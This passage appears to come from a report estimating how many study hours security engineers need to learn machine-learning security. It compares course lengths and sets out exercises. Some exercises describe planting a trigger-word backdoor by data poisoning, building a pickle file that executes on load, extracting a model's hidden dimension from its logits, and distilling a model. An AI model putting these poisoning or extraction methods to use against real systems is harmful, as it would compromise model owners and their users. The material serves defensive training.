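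Workforce surveys would be a poor substitute for measuring how long security professionals take to learn machine learning, because a manager can report that a team lacks AI skills without knowing how many hours of study the team would need.

### What course lengths suggest

Courses that teach security staff machine learning vocabulary usually seem to take two days. SEC411 has 14 hours of material and three labs, and covers tokens, training, poisoning and model theft, among other topics. Its brochure lists the same topics under the first two sections, so the time spent on each is unclear. Caltech offers security engineers a two-day course, six to eight hours a day, with labs on filtering content and restricting what AI agents can do.

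AbuGharbia's *SEC545* goes further in five days. Students should already know some Linux, Git, containers and Amazon cloud services. They fine-tune one model, train another and practise serialization attacks, and the course also covers model signing and the risks of Hugging Face. The rest of the week includes vector databases, agents and incident response. Only about four of the 19 labs in the syllabus involve making, tuning or loading a model. At the course's average of an hour and a half per lab, including lectures, those four take roughly six of the 30 hours. The syllabus does not include extraction or distillation.

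Hoelzer's course lasts 36 hours and requires only intermediate Python. Students build spam filters, malware detectors and other models, and one lab covers gradient descent and backpropagation. The course prepares students well to understand what weights are, but it does not cover how to protect them.

The longest course was for people moving in the opposite direction, from AI to security. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* announces four full-time weeks in London in August 2025 for AI researchers and engineers who were new to security. That is about 160 hours, or 20 weeks at eight hours a week. This is not a good estimate of the time a security engineer needs to learn machine learning, because the organisers recommended a good background in deep learning before the course began.

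The bootcamp's organisers divided the material into introductory security, security for AI infrastructure, and attacks on machine learning, and kept the last week for a project. The third part, which covered topics including backdoors and model extraction, is still a useful comparison. It took about 40 hours if the three parts were equal in length. A security engineer could skip much of the first part but would have to learn the machine learning that the bootcamp's students already knew.

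For research, the nearest comparison is a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, open to people regardless of previous experience. Over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, which is the closest thing to a measured outcome among these programmes. It is weak evidence about ordinary new hires, because Anthropic selected the fellows for promise and gave them mentors. A paper is also evidence of research skill rather than the ability to protect a company's checkpoints.

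| Programme | Intended for | Hours | Weeks at eight hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, SEC411 | Security staff new to AI | 14 | 2 |
| Caltech | Security engineers and architects | 12–16 | 2 |
| AbuGharbia, SEC545 | Security staff with hands-on experience | 30 | 4 |
| Hoelzer, SEC595 | Security staff who know some Python | 36 | 4½ |
| *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* | AI researchers and engineers new to security | About 160 | 20 |
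| Anthropic, fellowship | Promising researchers of any background | About 690 | 86 |

The last two figures assume a 40-hour week. SANS links both SEC545 and SEC595 to certification exams, but the course descriptions don't include before-and-after scores or figures on how students later performed at work. The hours show how much teaching an organiser could fit into a course that people would attend, but not how much a student needs.

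### Estimated hours for each gap

All the hours in the next table are estimates, because no study has measured them. They are for an engineer who has several years of security experience, can write simple Python, and has good written material and access to a computer that can train a small model.

The estimates below start from the lab times in two SANS courses. SEC595 spends 70% of its 36 hours on 30 labs, or about 50 minutes per lab. SEC545 allows an hour and a half per lab, including lectures. Instructors have already prepared those labs. Someone working alone has to install the software, find out why it fails and repeat the parts that went wrong. The shortest estimates therefore allow as much time for a whole subject as three to five SEC545 labs take, and the longest allow for several training runs.

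| Subject | Hours (estimate) | Prerequisite | What only the company can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and inference basics | 15–25 | Simple Python, school algebra | The order of its training stages |
| File formats | 4–8 | Python functions and imports | Which internal tools still load pickle without restrictions |
| Hubs | 4–8 | Git, cryptographic hashes | Who approves models, and which teams avoid the process |
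| Checkpoints | 10–20 | Training basics | How its clusters split, move and delete them |
| Deployment copies | 8–15 | Containers, cloud storage, quantization | Where the copies are, and what partners have agreed to |
| Poisoning | 15–30 | Fine-tuning, basic statistics | Who supplies and checks the post-training data |
| Extraction | 15–30 | Logits, some linear algebra | What each API returns, and to which customers |
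| Distillation | 20–40 | Fine-tuning, basic statistics | What real campaigns look like in its traffic |
| Total | 91–176 | | |

The whole list would take 11 to 22 weeks at eight hours a week, or 2 to 4.5 weeks full-time. The attack subjects (poisoning, extraction and distillation) would take 50 to 100 hours, compared with about 40 in the London bootcamp, which had instructors and students who already knew machine learning.

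Few people need everything at once. An infrastructure engineer could begin with the first five subjects, which take 41 to 76 hours, or about 5 to 10 weeks at eight hours a week. A product security engineer who reviews APIs might start with the basics, file formats, hubs and extraction, which take 38 to 71 hours. Someone hired to find distillation campaigns needs the basics, extraction and distillation, which take 50 to 95 hours.

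Eight hours of study a week is optimistic for anyone on call. If incidents use up one week in four, the 22 weeks at the top of the range become about 29. OpenAI's job advertisement for agent security includes an annual learning stipend, and the guide to Anthropic's teams lists one for education, but stipends don't stop on-call work from taking up study time.

The estimates could easily be off by a factor of two for a particular person. An engineer who writes Python every day will finish the file format exercises in a morning. Someone who last used algebra at school may need more than 30 hours for extraction, mostly to learn mathematics that is also useful elsewhere.

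The knowledge in the last column of the table will probably take months to learn, because a newcomer has to wait for events such as a training restart, a model release or a suspected distillation campaign. Six months is a reasonable guess for infrastructure and research security. Anthropic plans its Security Labs projects to last about that long, and the engineer works inside research teams. A newcomer who stays for one project should at least learn how those teams use checkpoints and what the teams would lose under tighter controls.

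### Exercises that show competence

A good exercise has a result that can be wrong and that a colleague should be able to check. The exercises below all use public models or models the learner makes.

**File formats.** The learner writes a pickle file that prints a line when loaded, then uses Python's pickle disassembler to list its instructions without loading it. PyTorch's restricted mode should refuse to load the file. The learner then converts a small pickle model to safetensors on a disposable machine and confirms that every array has the same name, shape and values. Finally, a colleague supplies three unfamiliar files, including one that is corrupted after the instruction that makes a harmless call. To pass, the learner must explain, before opening any of them, what each file would do.

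In the exercise on model hubs, the learner downloads a small model once by name and once by commit hash, then shows from the cache which revision each request fetched. A colleague changes one byte in a cached file, and the learner finds the changed file by recomputing the hashes. The learner then writes an approval record that would let someone else recall the model from every machine that has it. The record should also cover anything the model's configuration fetches from another repository.

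A model with ten million weights is enough for learning about checkpoints. In full precision, its weights take up 40 MB and Adam's running averages another 80 MB, so each checkpoint should be about 120 MB. The learner trains the model for 1,000 steps and saves every 100, which should produce ten checkpoints totaling about 1.2 GB. The learner then starts a second run, kills it at step 550, and resumes it from the checkpoint saved at step 500.

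If the resumed run restored everything, including the random state and the place in the data, its loss should closely match the uninterrupted run's. The learner should also resume once without the optimizer state, because the effect on the loss shows why a researcher who wants to continue training asks for the bigger file that includes it. The last task is to list every file the two runs left. Comparing the disk before and after will show whether the list missed a temporary file, a cached dataset or a copy that logging software made. If the software can upload files, the learner has to check the remote account too.

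To learn where deployment leaves copies of a model, the learner takes an open model with 1.5 billion weights and predicts its size at 16 bits (3 GB) and at 4 bits (0.75 GB plus the quantization scales). The learner then quantizes the model, serves it from two containers, retires it and deletes every copy. A colleague searches the machine for leftover copies, including in container images, the download cache and crash files. Most people will probably miss a copy the first time. They should do better on the second attempt, when they write an inventory before deployment.

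A security professional can learn as much about poisoning from a harmless backdoor as from a dangerous one. The learner fine-tunes a small model on 1,000 examples, 50 of which contain a trigger word and an answer in capitals, then tests it with and without the trigger. If none of 100 ordinary prompts produces capitals, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would produce no capitals in about one such test in 20. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 prompts. The learner also gives a colleague the poisoned model and a clean one, unlabeled, and sees whether the colleague can tell them apart within a day.

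Learners can practice model extraction on GPT-2 Small, an old open model that runs on a laptop. The learner collects the logits after 1,000 different prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this gives about 50 million numbers, or 200 MB at 4 bytes each. Singular value decomposition should show a sharp drop near 757, the figure that Carlini and colleagues found, although the configuration file gives the hidden dimension as 768. A learner who gets 757 and can explain the difference has understood the attack, whereas an answer of 768 was probably copied from the file. The learner then estimates what the same attack would cost against one of the company's own APIs, using only features that customers can enable.

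The **distillation** exercise has two halves. In the first, the learner picks an open teacher model whose licence allows training on its outputs, collects 2,000 of its answers to one type of problem, and fine-tunes a small student model on them. On 200 new problems, a rise from 40 correct answers to 60 is probably a real improvement, but a rise to 46 could well be chance.

The second half is closer to the daily job. A colleague generates traffic from 5,000 imaginary accounts and hides a campaign of 40 accounts among them. The data also includes an innocent company whose 40 employees share a payment card and a prompt template. The learner should find the campaign without recommending that anyone close the company's accounts, and should write down which evidence distinguished the campaign from the company. Real campaigns adapt when they are caught, so passing this exercise does not make someone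 ready to run enforcement alone.

### What speeds learning up and what slows it down

AI assistants can save self-taught people much of the time they lose to installation errors and unfamiliar code. SANS already assumes that students use them. SEC411 includes a learning assistant, and AbuGharbia lists experience with AI coding tools as a prerequisite. In its detection and response job advertisement, OpenAI looks for people who enjoy directing AI tools instead of doing everything by hand.

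An assistant can complete most of these exercises outright, so an engineer who asks one to resume a training run may learn almost nothing. If the engineer first writes down the expected file sizes, the expected loss and the likely location of every copy, the assistant can do the typing and the engineer will still learn from any results they didn't predict. It is unknown how much time an assistant saves, and the saving is smaller when the code is confidential, because engineers can't paste internal training software into an outside service.

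Time with researchers probably helps most with the company-specific part. Anthropic places its Security Labs engineers with the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. Google DeepMind's red team combines AI researchers and offensive security engineers, so they can learn from each other. A smaller version would be for new security engineers to watch one restart, one release and one request for checkpoint access while the researcher explains each decision. If 20 new engineers a year each need ten hours of this, it would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one researcher's time, which is little compared with the time lost when a control makes an entire team wait.

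A company can also reduce how many people have to learn a subject. According to the candidate guide, one of Anthropic's teams builds shared libraries, including one for secure serialization, so that other engineers can work safely without becoming security experts. With the serialization library, most security staff wouldn't need to know every detail of pickle either, though the people who maintain it and anyone investigating an incident still would.

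Secrecy makes learning take longer. A developer that divides its staff into compartments may ask a security engineer to protect a training system whose details the engineer is not allowed to see. Outside programmes can't supply those details either. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, so even four months of full-time research may teach them little about the company's own clusters.

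One solution is to let newcomers practice on realistic systems with a model that isn't worth stealing. They could train a tiny model on public text using the company's real checkpoint and deployment software, then try to find every copy of the model. Anthropic's Security Labs are building a mock research environment to measure how strict isolation affects productivity, and a copy of a similar environment could also be used to teach newcomers. The software may reveal valuable techniques, so the company would have to leave out the most secret parts.

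Unfamiliar mathematics is less of an obstacle than it first seems, because most subjects in the table require only an understanding of how it works. Hoelzer teaches it this way, without expecting students to do the mathematics themselves. Extraction is the main exception, because someone who can't interpret the drop in singular values can't tell whether an attack succeeded. For poisoning and distillation, probability matters more than calculus, and many detection engineers already have a feel for probability from tuning alerts on rare events.

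### How soon the knowledge dates

SANS's courses show how quickly teaching in this area changes. AbuGharbia's earlier *SEC545* lasted three days, with 18 hours of material and 11 labs. SANS's *5-day BETA SEC545* followed on 9–13 February 2026, and the current version has 20 labs, at least nine of them new. SANS also adds modules and labs to SEC411 during students' four months of access. Some of this growth reflects new products and agent protocols, so it overstates how fast knowledge about model weights goes out of date.

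The principles stay useful longest. John Young's 1974 formula still gives a sensible interval between checkpoints, and the 2016 extraction attack still works on simple classifiers.

Facts about particular products can go out of date within months. The oldest safe version of PyTorch went from 2.6 to 2.10 in nine months, and one OpenAI model's support for log-probabilities changed while customers were still discussing it.

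An engineer should therefore memorise the mechanisms and look up version details as needed. Keeping up plausibly takes two to four hours a month (again an estimate), or 24 to 48 hours a year, about a quarter of the original study time. The extraction exercise is worth repeating whenever the company changes an API, and the checkpoint and deployment exercises whenever it replaces its training or serving software. New research may show that a protection the team relies on no longer works.
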